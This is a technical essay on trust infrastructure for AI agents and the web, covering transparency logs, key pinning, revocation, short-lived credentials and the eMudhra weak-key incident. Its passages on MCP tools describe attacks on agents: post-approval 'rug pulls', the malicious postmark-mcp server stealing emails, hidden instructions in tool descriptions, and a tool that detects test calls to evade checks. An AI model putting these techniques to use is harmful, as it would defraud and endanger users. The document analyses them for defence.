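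The log follows a design from the IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group. SCITT covers many kinds of signed statements. An auditor might sign the statement "Version 1.4.0 passed our tests" and send it to a transparency service. The service adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof that others can check offline. The auditor cannot later deny having made the statement or secretly replace it, but the statement may still be wrong. The April draft by Courtney and colleagues is inconsistent about how closely ANS follows SCITT. One part requires every log to operate as a SCITT service, while another describes formal compliance as a future goal.

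Any organization may run an ANS log, including the RA whose registrations it records. A company that ran both could register a false agent and use a split view to hide the entry from the domain's owner. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not hold if the RA and the log's operator collude. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root regularly on an outside distributed ledger, where everyone can see the same value. However, their five-step check for high-assurance clients does not compare the root with the ledger, so a client that followed only those steps would not notice a split view.

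The log's signatures may also become forgeable while its entries are still needed. ANS uses the ECDSA P-256 signature method by default. Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys of that type on 15 March 2027, as part of its move to post-quantum cryptography. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* points out that quantum computers threaten the authentication of web connections only once they exist. But someone who had one could also forge an old log root to support a false history. Independent copies of the real roots would expose the forgery. The draft requires software to support a change of method, so ANS could switch before anyone has such a computer.

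### Who watches, and who refuses

ANS monitors compare an agent's records with the log and should detect a change in DNS within 24 hours. This could work better than CT monitoring, which usually leaves the owner to decide whether a certificate is genuine.

Suppose again that attackers take over the .example registry for 90 minutes and register version 1.4.1 of the booking agent. Once the company has its DNS back, the records for version 1.4.1 disappear, and a monitor should report the mismatch. The RA cannot act on a single monitor's report, so it waits for more and then checks the evidence itself. Its first response is to suppress the agent, which removes it from search services but leaves its identity certificate valid.

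One ANS rule would make this attack worse. If a different operator registers an agent at a domain that already has one, Courtney and colleagues require the RA to revoke the earlier registration. The rule makes sense when a domain has been sold, but in a hijack the RA would revoke the real booking agent's registration unless the attackers had registered under the company's own provider identity. Revocation is permanent, so the company would have to register its agent again. A waiting period before revocation would give the company time to object.

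Browsers effectively require web certificates to be logged by rejecting those without signed certificate timestamps, but ANS clients need not check the log. A thief with a private CA's key could therefore issue false identity certificates without logging them. These certificates would not appear in the web's CT logs either, because browsers' logging rules do not cover private CAs.

A payment tool could refuse any caller that lacked a log receipt for its exact certificate. Agents can already attach a receipt to the description they publish, so this check would work even if the log were offline. The tool would still need a recent status to check whether the RA had revoked the registration since the receipt was issued.

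The booking company could monitor its own name more easily than Cloudflare could. If it releases a new version every week, it should find 52 new registrations a year. A short program can match each registration to a release, and the company should investigate any that doesn't match. It would also need an alarm that goes off if the program fails, as DigiNotar's broken test showed.

### What agents should log

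A log could also cover tool descriptions, delegations or every action an agent takes. The volume would differ enormously. Suppose there are ten million agents, and each gets a new version and tool description every week. Each agent also handles 100 tasks a day, with three delegations and 20 actions per task. If a description takes 4 kilobytes and any other entry takes 1, the totals are:

| What the log records | Entries per year | Entries per second | Storage per year |
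|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 520 million | 16 | 0.5 terabytes |
| Tool descriptions | 520 million | 16 | 2 terabytes |
| Delegations | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 | 1,100 terabytes |
| Actions | 7.3 trillion | 230,000 | 7,300 terabytes |

An inclusion proof would remain small, needing only 43 hashes, or 1,376 bytes, even with 7.3 trillion entries. Monitoring would be much harder, because anyone checking all the actions would have to download about 230 megabytes every second. Large companies could do that, but few others could. The Fina certificates went unchallenged even in logs that were far easier to search.

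The number of identities is manageable, but the RAs might not keep up with registrations. These agents would produce about 59,000 registrations an hour. The April draft sets a target of 1,000 an hour for an RA, so ANS would need about 60 RAs working at that rate.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than volume to logging delegations and actions publicly. A burglar could learn from a public record of the Lisbon booking when the traveller's home will be empty. Publishing only a hash of the booking might not hide the details. An attacker who knew the traveller's name and the format of the entry might have to try 1,000 hotels, 365 arrival dates, 14 lengths of stay and 600 prices, or about 3 billion combinations, which a modern graphics card can hash in seconds. Adding a secret random number to the details before hashing them would prevent this guessing, but the time of the entry could still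 reveal some information.

Public tool descriptions raise fewer privacy concerns because their publishers already show them to strangers. Logging them would make it harder to deceive reviewers. If clients accepted only descriptions whose hashes were in the log, a publisher could not show auditors one text and customers another without putting both hashes in the public log. The log would still not cover instructions that a skill fetches from elsewhere.

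A payment company could keep its log private and publish only the root. Publishing one root an hour would produce 8,760 roots a year, or about 280 kilobytes. The traveller's app would receive an inclusion proof for the €495 booking, and the company could not later change the amount without contradicting a root it had already published. Outsiders could not search such a log for false charges, and the company could leave a charge out. The app could catch an omission only by comparing the log entries with the traveller's bank statement.

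## Remembering a key or a tool description

The booking company can learn from a log about a false certificate for book.example only after a CA has issued it. A client that has stored the company's real key can reject the false certificate during the connection. In this technique, called pinning, a client stores a key, a certificate or a tool description and rejects a different one later.

The client first has to learn which key to store. The client's maker can build the key into the software. The client can store whatever key it receives at first contact, which engineers call trust on first use. Or the site can announce its keys and tell clients how long to remember them.

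### The built-in pins that exposed DigiNotar

In 2011 Google built pins for most of its own sites into Chrome 13. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011) explains that any certificate chain for those sites had to include a key from a short list of keys belonging to VeriSign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google's own issuer. Chrome stored hashes of keys because CAs often reissue a certificate with new dates but the same key, which would change a hash of the whole certificate.

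DigiNotar was not on Chrome's list of approved issuers for Google, so Chrome rejected the intruder's certificate and showed an error message. Softpedia's *Rogue Google SSL Certificate Found in the Wild* credits that message with the discovery. The Gmail user who reported it went by "Alibo" and suspected the Iranian government or an internet provider, according to Claburn's *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity* (2011).

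Trust on first use gave a much weaker signal. In the comments under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), one reader described weeks of warnings from a Firefox extension that reported changed certificates on Google's sites. The reader had assumed that Google's servers used different certificates, which may well have been true. The extension could detect a change but not determine whether Google had made it, whereas Chrome's list came from Google, which knew its own issuers.

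Built-in pins suit only a few large sites, because the browser maker has to maintain the list. In 2017, Mozilla's list covered 479 domains, mostly belonging to Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Twitter, Mozilla and the Tor project, according to *Mission Accomplished?*.

### Pins that a site announces

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let any site set its own pins. Three Google engineers, Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, defined a line that a server could add to its replies. For book.example it might have looked like this, with the hashes written out:

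```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=5184000;
    pin-sha256="hash of key A";
    pin-sha256="hash of key B"
```

A browser handled it in three steps:

1. It checked the certificate in the usual way and read the line. It stored the pins only if one matched a key in the certificate chain and another did not. The second was the backup pin, for a spare key pair that the company was supposed to keep offline.
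2. For the next 5,184,000 seconds, or 60 days, it compared every certificate chain from book.example with the pins. If nothing matched, it closed the connection, and the user could not click past the error.
3. Each successful visit replaced the stored pins and restarted the 60 days.

Evans and colleagues thought a maximum age of about 60 days was a reasonable balance. A short maximum age gives little protection to people who visit rarely, while a long one makes any mistake last longer. They also acknowledged that an attacker who had a valid certificate and intercepted the first connection could make the browser remember the attacker's keys.

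### Losing the keys

Suppose the booking company keeps key A and key B on the same server, and a disk failure destroys both on 1 June. The company can get a new certificate within minutes, and new customers can connect. But a customer who last visited on 31 May can't connect until the pins expire on 30 July. The company can't cancel the pins by announcing a maximum age of zero, because browsers accept that instruction only over a connection that passes the pin check.

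If 60,000 customers had visited in the previous 60 days, with their last visits spread evenly, 45,000 would still be locked out after 15 days and 30,000 after 30. The most recent visitors, probably the best customers, would be locked out the longest.

A backup key in a safe would have prevented this. The company could also have pinned its CA's key, so that any new certificate from the same CA would work, but that gives less protection. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning*, a survey from March 2016, found that the most commonly pinned key belonged to a Let's Encrypt intermediate. The attackers in the September 2026 registry hijacks mostly got their certificates from Let's Encrypt, and a pin on that CA would not have blocked those certificates.

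### Why browsers dropped it

Attackers could also use pins to lock visitors out of a site, which Evans and colleagues called hostile pinning. Suppose attackers hijack the .example registry for 90 minutes, get a certificate for book.example and announce their own pins. Anyone who visits during the hijack without existing pins stores the attackers' keys and can't reach the real site for up to 60 days. This works even if the booking company has never used HPKP.

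Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) describes another version, in which an intruder on the company's server quietly turns pinning on, waits until many customers have stored the pins, then removes the keys. The intruder could then demand a ransom for them.

Few sites took these risks. Netcraft found HPKP on fewer than 4,100 certificates, or 0.09% of those in its survey, and about a third of the sites had set it up incorrectly. The most common mistake was leaving out the backup pin, which made browsers ignore the whole policy. *Mission Accomplished?* counted 6,616 protected domains in a 2017 scan of 193 million and found that some sites had copied the example pins from the standard.

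Google announced in October 2017 that it would remove HPKP from Chrome. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) justified the removal because reliable pins were hard to choose, users could be locked out, and there was a risk of hostile pinning, though Palmer had not heard even a rumor of the last. Safari and Edge did not support HPKP. Chrome dropped it in January 2019, and Mozilla began turning it off in Firefox later that year.

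Palmer recommended Certificate Transparency instead. Several participants in the discussion objected that logs reveal an attack only afterwards. One wrote that "nobody is going to audit the log for www.podunk.com", and Cloudflare later failed to notice the certificates for 1.1.1.1, which showed that even a large company could miss entries. But ignoring a log leaves a small site no worse off than having no log, whereas neglecting a pin could make the site unreachable for two months.

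### DANE

DANE, the technique behind ANS's Silver level, puts the pin in DNS as a signed hash of the company's key or certificate. The client does not need to have visited before, and a mistake, once corrected, lasts only until resolvers drop the old record. If the company lost its key and the record had a time to live of one hour, customers could connect again about an hour after the company published a new hash. For a planned change, the company could publish the old and new hashes together and switch keys an hour later.

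DANE never caught on with browsers. *Mission Accomplished?* found only 1,697 domains with DANE records, and 22% of those lacked the valid signatures DANE requires. In the discussion of Palmer's notice, one engineer, Phillip Hallam-Baker, blamed the need to update DNS by hand whenever a server changed, the delay from extra lookups, and network equipment that blocked unfamiliar records. In the same discussion, Sleevi, a co-author of HPKP, objected more broadly to letting sites require particular CAs, because each browser has its own list of accepted CAs and a site cannot predict how that list will change. The objection would also apply to DANE records that name a CA.

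For a booking agent that spends several seconds comparing hotels, the dependence on DNS matters more than the extra lookups, because someone who hijacks the registry can replace the record.

| Method | How the owner changes the key | Does it stop a registry hijacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in pins | Asks the software maker for an update | Yes, unless the hijacker uses a CA on the list |
| Trust on first use | Persuades each client to accept the new key | Only for clients that connected before the hijack |
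| HPKP | Announces the new key before using it | Only for earlier visitors, and not if the hijacker uses a pinned CA |
| DANE | Publishes a new DNS record | No, once the hijacker has replaced the signed records |

Pinning protects a client from a hijack because the pin it stores does not depend on DNS. For the same reason, the owner cannot correct the pin through DNS. If the owner has no other safe way to change it, an ordinary key change causes an outage.

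Once web certificates last no more than 47 days, a company that makes a new key for each one will change keys about eight times a year. A travel-booking agent that remembered only the current web key would stop working at each change. It could avoid these outages by instead remembering a long-lived key that the company uses only to approve its new web keys. If the company lost that long-lived key, the agent could keep fetching prices but hold all payments until someone had confirmed its replacement by another route. A browser has few such options, since it cannot tell which parts of a site are safe to use with an unknown key.

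### Tools that change after approval

A tool can keep its name, address and key but start doing something else. Under MCP, a server sends the client a list of its tools with their descriptions, and it can change a description after the user has approved the tool. Researchers call a harmful change of this kind a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) found that clients typically remember an approval by the tool's name and do not recheck its full definition before each use. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats from March 2026, reported that clients still did not alert users to changed definitions.

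Koi Security traced the fake email server postmark-mcp's theft of users' emails to a single line of code added in version 1.0.16. The publisher, "phanpak", released that version on 17 September 2025 and later deleted the package (The Hacker News, 2025).

A client that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed on harmless code, but most users probably first installed the package after it turned malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious release, version 1.0.16. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. If these were spread evenly over the ten days until Koi's report, about 330 came before version 1.0.16, and everyone else would have pinned the malicious version at first contact.

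### How often tools change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the text or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Another 12,743 servers had published only one version, so the 51.1% that changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

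Many silent changes probably just improved the wording. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying, because clients might send data to a new operator without being notified. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. Only 56% of a hand-checked sample of warnings were real problems, so the link is better evidence of careless maintenance than of attacks.

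Change is slower over shorter periods. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records, but only 3.3% of descriptions, changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers observed often enough never changed. Bharti also found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that change most would catch about a fifth of later description changes among servers already seen and would miss new servers altogether. Comparing the hash of every description takes little computation and catches all the changes.

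Both studies cover what publishers submit to the registry. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained the tool definitions that an AI model reads, so nobody can use the registry to measure how often those definitions change.

### What a hash can catch

A client can hash a tool's name, description and list of inputs when the user approves it, then hash them again before each use and compare the two. If even one word has changed, the client stops and asks the user to approve the tool again. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions for each version and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to another host.

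Frequent approval requests would teach people to click "yes". At Bharti's rates, a user with 40 servers would get about 1.3 requests a month for changed descriptions, or 4.8 for any change to a server's record. One or two a month seems bearable for one person, but a company with thousands of agents would need software to review the changes. That software could not safely approve edits just because they are small, since a hidden instruction may be only one sentence long.

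| What the client remembers | Catches a rewritten description? | Catches new code in an installed package? | Catches new code on a remote server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's key | No | No | No |
| Hash of the description | Yes | No | No |
| Hash of the package | Only if the package contains the text | Yes | No |
| Version number | Only if the publisher changes the number | Only if the publisher changes the number | Only if the publisher changes the number |
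| Answers to test calls | Not directly | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A publisher's signature on each version would stop an outsider who broke into the download site but lacked the signing key. It would not have stopped phanpak, who could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the earlier ones. Pinning an exact package is stronger, but it blocks security fixes until someone approves them.

Remote servers are the hardest case, because the client never receives their code. *ProbeID* (2026) tests their behavior instead. It calls a tool at approval, records the answers and how much they vary, and repeats the calls later. Over 77 days, seven tools drifted from their original answers. One of them kept the same version number, so pinning the version would not have revealed the change. In a simulated rug pull, checking tools at the time of use cut corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

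Some honest tools give different answers every time. In the study, a tool that reported current conditions differed completely from its reference throughout because its data was live. Hotel prices also change, so a test of the booking agent would have to allow for that. A dishonest operator could also learn to recognize the test calls, then quote the correct €380 whenever the travel agent program ran its usual test and €400 for real bookings, without changing the key, description or version number. The traveller would have to compare the bill with the hotel's own price to find the €20 difference.

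## Withdrawing trust after a failure

A traveller who finds the €20 overcharge can stop using the booking agent, but everyone else's software will keep accepting the agent's credentials until they expire or someone revokes them.

A certificate contains its end date, so it can expire without anyone sending a message. An issuer can revoke a certificate before that date, but revocation protects only the relying parties that learn of it. A software maker can also distrust an issuer altogether, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. Its software then rejects all of that issuer's certificates, including those that were properly issued.

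Suppose a thief copies the private key of book.example on Monday and the booking company notices on Wednesday. The certificate may still be valid for months, and the CA has done nothing wrong. The company needs the certificate revoked, but revocation hardly worked for most of the web's history.

### Asking the issuer

In the older method, the CA signs and publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a file of the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. The client downloads the file and looks for the serial number of the certificate it has just received. If a CA had revoked 500,000 certificates and each entry took 40 bytes, the list would be 20 megabytes, a lot to download before opening one web page.

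The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query. The client sends a certificate's serial number to the CA's server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Each query reveals to the CA which site somebody is visiting and delays the connection.

Browser makers also had to decide what to do when an OCSP query got no answer. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may block all other traffic until a guest logs in on a page that itself uses TLS, so the browser can't check that page's certificate. If browsers had rejected every certificate without an answer, a fault at one CA's server would have taken all its customers' sites offline. Most browsers therefore treated a missing answer as "good", a policy called soft fail. But a thief with the key to book.example usually has to control the victim's connection to use it, and can then block the OCSP query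 too.

A web server can also fetch the signed OCSP answer itself and attach it to the handshake, which is called stapling. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but someone who has stolen the server's key can leave the answer out, and few clients require one. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists.

### Lists that browsers deliver

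Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to their users in the background. The browser checks certificates against this local copy, so an attacker on the connection has no query to block.

Chrome's revocation list, CRLSets, is a short selection that Google uses mainly for emergencies. Mozilla's OneCRL, introduced in 2015, mostly covers intermediate certificates. Mozilla later added CRLite, which also covers ordinary website certificates and has to fit millions of revocations into a small file.

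The original CRLite design recorded revoked certificates in a chain of Bloom filters. A Bloom filter matches every item put into it, but it also matches some other items by mistake. Suppose there are 100 million certificates, one million of them revoked, and each filter wrongly matches 1% of everything else. The first filter holds the revoked million and wrongly matches 990,000 good certificates. Mozilla can find all these errors because the public logs give it the full set of certificates, so it puts the 990,000 into a second filter. That filter wrongly matches about 10,000 revoked certificates, which go into a third, and so on until no errors remain. Firefox now uses a more compact structure for the same job.

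### Letting certificates run out sooner

Shorter certificates help clients that never check revocation at all. If a thief steals a key at a random moment in a certificate's life of *T* days, the time left is on average *T*/2. The CA/Browser Forum has adopted this schedule:

| Issued from | Maximum life | Average time a stolen key stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
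| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The figures in the last column apply if the company uses each certificate until its final day, but most companies will renew earlier to be safe. If the booking company replaces a 47-day certificate and its key after 30 days, a thief who steals the key while it is in use can use it for another 17 to 47 days, or 32 on average. This limit holds only if the thief has lost access to the server by the time the key is replaced, because otherwise they can steal the new key as well.

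Renewing certificates more often causes little trouble if software does it, but a good deal if people do it by hand. A company with 1,000 certificates that switches from yearly to monthly renewal goes from 1,000 renewals a year to 12,000. If one renewal in a thousand fails without anybody noticing, the company will have twelve outages a year instead of one.

The 47-day limit applies only to website certificates. Intermediate certificates usually last for years, and whoever holds an intermediate's key can issue a new website certificate every month. In October 2026, it turned out that anyone could have issued website certificates with six intermediates from eMudhra, an Indian CA, and signed programs with two more.

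### Eight keys between 4 and 237

The eight keys belong to a type called elliptic-curve keys, on a curve named P-384. The private key is a whole number *d*. The public key is a point on the curve:

public key = *d* × *G*

*G* is a fixed, public starting point, and multiplying means adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's arithmetic. Computing the public key from *d* is quick, but recovering *d* from the public key is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, since there are about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ of those.

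eMudhra's keys should have filled 48 bytes with random data. Instead the first 47 bytes were all zero, as Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains. The one remaining byte can take 256 values, and zero is not a valid key, so an attacker computes 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on, and finds the match within 255 steps. Because all eight keys use the same *G*, a single count up to 237 finds every one of them. Helme recovered them on a laptop in under a second:

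| What the intermediates could sign | Private keys | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-validated website certificates | 156 and 230 | 8 and 8 |
| Organization-validated website certificates | 155 and 4 | 8 and 3 |
| Extended validation website certificates | 115 and 56 | 7 and 6 |
| Code-signing certificates | 66 and 237 | 7 and 8 |

The certificates passed the usual format and curve checks because 4 × *G* is as valid a point as any other. Only someone who tried small numbers as private keys would have noticed the problem.

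In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) describes nearly finding the key while developing badkeys, a tool that searches for insecure public keys. In November 2025 a contributor, Theo Buehler, proposed that badkeys test for small elliptic-curve keys. Hanno already had a script that generated keys up to 16 for the common curves, and regularly scanned a database of all current intermediates. Adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the eMudhra key, whose value was 4, eleven months earlier. Hanno looked for a more elegant method instead and then turned to other work.

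The person who found the keys, who goes by "Wayne", reported them to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra on 17 October 2026. As proof, Wayne had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys, according to the researchers' own account, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

| Date in October | Response |
|---|---|
| 17, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
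| 17, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the intermediates in Firefox; Chrome blocks them the same evening |
| 19 | Apple begins blocking them; makers of other software that keeps its own root list receive a private warning |
| 20 | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla makes the case public |
| 22 | eMudhra announces that it is leaving the business |
| 23 | Apple also blocks an eMudhra root |

Mozilla took two hours and 53 minutes to block the compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates. Users did not have to update or restart Firefox because OneCRL delivered the block, Jackson told Mozilla's security policy forum in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*.

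### How eMudhra explains it

The researchers established that the keys were weak and that eMudhra had generated them incorrectly. How that happened rests on eMudhra's word.

A CA creates its most important keys in a scripted procedure called a "key ceremony". eMudhra initially blamed a flaw in the script it used the day it made these keys in April 2025, according to a preliminary account on Mozilla's bug tracker quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026). *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) summarizes the fuller account. Staff were running a modified script to test moving keys to other data centers, and a bug in it produced a second, weak set of keys with names almost identical to those of the proper ones. eMudhra then put the weak keys into the certificates.

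A warning came within weeks, on 29 May 2025, when eMudhra published revocation lists for six of the new intermediates with signatures that did not verify. Outsiders reported the problem. eMudhra told Mozilla at the time that a manual process had pointed to the wrong key and that a second person's check had failed. It now says it had signed the lists with the strong keys, which did not match the certificates. It then re-signed them with the weak keys, which removed the error message but left the fault in place for another 17 months.

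eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. Hochstein was still waiting for the report on 1 November, so the script and the mixed-up names remain the company's explanation rather than an independent finding. India's technology ministry opened its own investigation on 21 October, according to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026).

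eMudhra said it had found no evidence of misuse, Free Press Journal reported in *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. But the company's own records could not show whether anyone had worked out the keys, because an attacker could have done so from the public certificates at any time in those 18 months without accessing eMudhra's systems. The researchers write that they do not know whether anyone attacked software outside the browsers.

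When eMudhra announced its exit from the web certificate business, its board said the business brought in only about 1% of revenue and no longer justified the trouble. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) also reports the chairman's view that the company handled the case diligently, revoking the intermediates within 14 hours of discovery. Customers still had to replace about 30,000 certificates, by eMudhra's estimate. The company says it never issued a customer certificate from the eight intermediates, so those 30,000 were presumably sound and had to be replaced only because eMudhra had issued them.

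### Safe browsers, exposed programs

Browsers were fairly safe even before the block. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari require proof that website certificates were submitted to public logs, and the logs contain no certificate from these intermediates for the whole period. The logs cover website certificates, so they don't show whether anyone signed programs with keys 66 and 237.

Most other software had neither protection. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), Python, Node.js, Go, Java and git among the clients that, by default, trust a list of roots stored on disk without checking revocation or requiring proof of logging, so eMudhra's revocation made no difference to them. Greig (2026) notes in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that an attacker would still have had to intercept the connection. But counting to four was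 now enough to get a certificate, even for someone who had poisoned only one DNS resolver and could never have fooled a CA that checks from several places.

Those clients needed new software. The researchers list repaired versions, including two of Go, three of Node.js, and certifi 2026.10.19, the package that supplies many Python programs with their roots. Some projects were still working on their repairs when the list appeared. According to an Apple notice quoted in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026), curl, git and Python's command-line program on Macs read their roots from a separate file and do not apply Apple's block. Apple promised to correct the file in a later system update.

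Many of these programs also had no way to block a single intermediate, so their makers had to remove a root. Mozilla did this in NSS, the library whose root list many other projects copy, and Jackson warned that some legitimate servers would become unreachable until they changed certificates. Removing eMudhra's root was not always enough, because in May 2025 another CA, Sectigo, had signed certificates for the same eight keys with one of its own older roots. Such cross-signing helps a CA reach devices that lack its root, but here it also gave forged certificates a second path to a trusted root.

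Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, told Ars Technica that the clean-up would be "bigger than Heartbleed", the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. He expected it to drag on in household devices, forgotten servers and tools that carry their own copy of the roots. On 30 October, Cloudflare was still measuring how much of the internet remained exposed (*4 real?*, 2026).

### What agent software checks

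Agents mostly connect through the libraries on Helme's list. According to their documentation, Python does not check revocation lists by default, Go does not check for revocation when it verifies a certificate, and Node.js has built-in roots copied from Mozilla's list and fixed at each release. The official Python libraries for MCP and A2A have used the web client httpx, which takes its roots from certifi by default. The MCP library for JavaScript normally runs on Node.js.

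An agent built on these libraries has the same gaps unless its developer fills them. An agent that uses an up-to-date copy of Chrome has Chrome's protection for the pages it opens in the browser, but not for the tools it calls through a library.

Suppose the travel agent's developer packaged the program with all its libraries in September 2026 and has not rebuilt it since. In December the program still accepts a certificate for book.example signed with the key 4. The developer may have updated the server the program runs on and believe that this fixed the problem, but the program still reads the older list in its own package. The researchers set up test servers that use certificates from the weak intermediates, and any client that connects to one without an error is still exposed. An operator could run that test from inside each agent's package in a few minutes.

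### Credentials that last an hour

Inside companies, some engineers avoid revocation by issuing credentials that expire almost at once. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs this way, and SPIRE is the software that most often implements it. For the booking agent it would work like this:

1. The company registers a name, such as spiffe://book.example/booking-agent, and describes the program entitled to it, for instance by its user account or the package it runs from.
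2. When the agent starts, a helper program on the same machine inspects it and compares what it finds with the description.
3. If they match, the agent gets a certificate for that name, valid for one hour by default.
4. The helper renews it after about half that time, with a new key.
5. To stop the agent, the company deletes the registration. The next renewal fails.

A certificate stolen while in use has 30 to 60 minutes left, 45 on average, and relying parties don't have to check a revocation list. In 45 minutes, a thief with a payment agent's certificate could still take €27,000 by making one €600 charge a minute. TLS doesn't recheck a certificate during a connection, so the payment tool should close each connection when the caller's certificate expires.

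Constant renewal makes the issuer's uptime critical. A million agents on this schedule would need about 556 new certificates a second. If the issuer went down, every agent could keep working for half an hour, but half would have stopped after 45 minutes and all of them after an hour. The issuer's signing key also has to stay online, unlike a web root key, which can be kept offline in a locked room.

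SPIFFE was also designed for programs under one organization's control. The payment tool's operator would first have to accept the booking company's issuer, preferably only for names under book.example. If twenty copies of the booking agent share one name, the company cannot withdraw a misbehaving copy's credentials without stopping the other nineteen, so it would have to register each copy separately.

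ANS could use short-lived certificates too. A private CA may issue ANS identity certificates that last a day or ten years. If they lasted a day, registry hijackers would have much less time to use one after the owner recovered the domain.

### Stopping the agents an agent has hired

Access tokens raise the same choice. OAuth has a standard request for revoking a token, but many tokens are self-contained, so the payment tool checks only the signature and expiry date, without contacting the authorization server. Such a token works until it expires, even if the server has since recorded it as revoked. MCP's authorization rules therefore recommend short-lived access tokens.

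Short token lifetimes can add up along a chain of agents. Suppose the travel agent, the booking agent and the payment agent each use tokens that last ten minutes, and the traveller presses "stop" at 14:00, just after the travel agent has renewed its token. That token still works until 14:10. Just before then, the travel agent can give the booking agent a new token that lasts until about 14:20, and the booking agent can later do the same for the payment agent, which could still charge the card at 14:29. If no token may outlast the one it came from, all three tokens expire by 14:10.

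Macaroons, the tokens that any holder can narrow, allow faster revocation. Every copy carries the number that the payment tool gave the original token. When the traveller presses "stop", the app can tell the payment tool to refuse that number. Every token derived from the original then fails at its next use, even if nobody knows how many agents the booking agent has hired.

None of this affects an agent that uses its own account, such as the booking agent with the €10,000 limit. The payment tool would have to stop that account from using the traveller's card. Revocation also does not undo a payment already made, so the traveller needs a refund.

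### The case for asking every time

Browser makers had good reasons to give up online checks, but those reasons are weaker for payments between agents. A person waiting for a page notices a delay of a tenth of a second, but the same delay makes little difference to a booking agent. Privacy matters less when the payment tool checks its own records, because the check gives it no information it didn't already have.

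The eMudhra case also offers some support. Jackson told software makers that they needed to do nothing if their clients reliably checked revocation and rejected a certificate when revocation information was missing. Such a client would have been safe as soon as it received eMudhra's revocation, without an update or a rebuilt package.

A client would have had to check the revocation status of the intermediate certificate as well as the website's. Anyone who worked out the intermediate's key could have forged a website certificate containing the address of their own status server, then signed the answer "good" with the same key. The intermediate's own status comes from the root above it, and nobody has reported the root's key as weak.

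A strict client stops working when the status service does. If the service is available 99.9% of the time, a payment tool that handles 10,000 bookings a day would delay about ten of them, and an attacker who could block the service would delay them all. The travel agent could keep searching and comparing prices using an hour-old status answer, and require a fresh one only before it pays. During an outage, the traveller might lose the room at €380 and have to take the one at €495, but that is a smaller loss than sending €600 to a thief.

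## Who supervises the issuers

A payment tool that checks for revoked certificates before every charge still relies on the CA to issue certificates carefully and revoke them promptly. The website owners who choose a CA have little reason to reward it for doing either.

Suppose a careful CA charges the booking company €60 a year and a careless one charges €40. Customers see the same page with either certificate. An attacker could get a false certificate for book.example from the careless CA even if the company used the careful one, so the extra €20 buys almost no safety. The traveller, whose card details are at risk, has no say in the choice. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free, which removes the price difference, but website owners still gain little by looking for the most careful issuer.

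### What each supervisor can do

Several groups supervise CAs on users' behalf:

| Supervisor | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Root programmes | Admit a CA, set conditions, restrict it or remove it | Google and Microsoft also run CAs |
| CA/Browser Forum | Agree on common rules by vote | It cannot punish anyone |
| Auditors | Examine a CA's records and procedures every year | The CA hires and pays them |
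| Readers of public incident reports | Question a CA about a failure and check its answers | Somebody has to notice the failure |

A CA/Browser Forum ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and a majority of those cast by makers of browsers and similar software. The Forum's *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC099* lists votes from only four software makers (Apple, Cisco, Google and Mozilla), any two of which could have blocked the ballot.

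A root programme can also change the rules without a vote. Public web certificates could once identify a client as well as a server, so the booking agent could have presented one when it called the payment tool. In February 2025, Google changed Chrome's root policy to end this use, as Ristić (2025) describes in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. GoDaddy told its customers that from 15 June 2026 Chrome would not trust new certificates that also allow client authentication. The use Google ended mostly concerned other companies' software. ANS avoids the restriction because private CAs issue its identity certificates.

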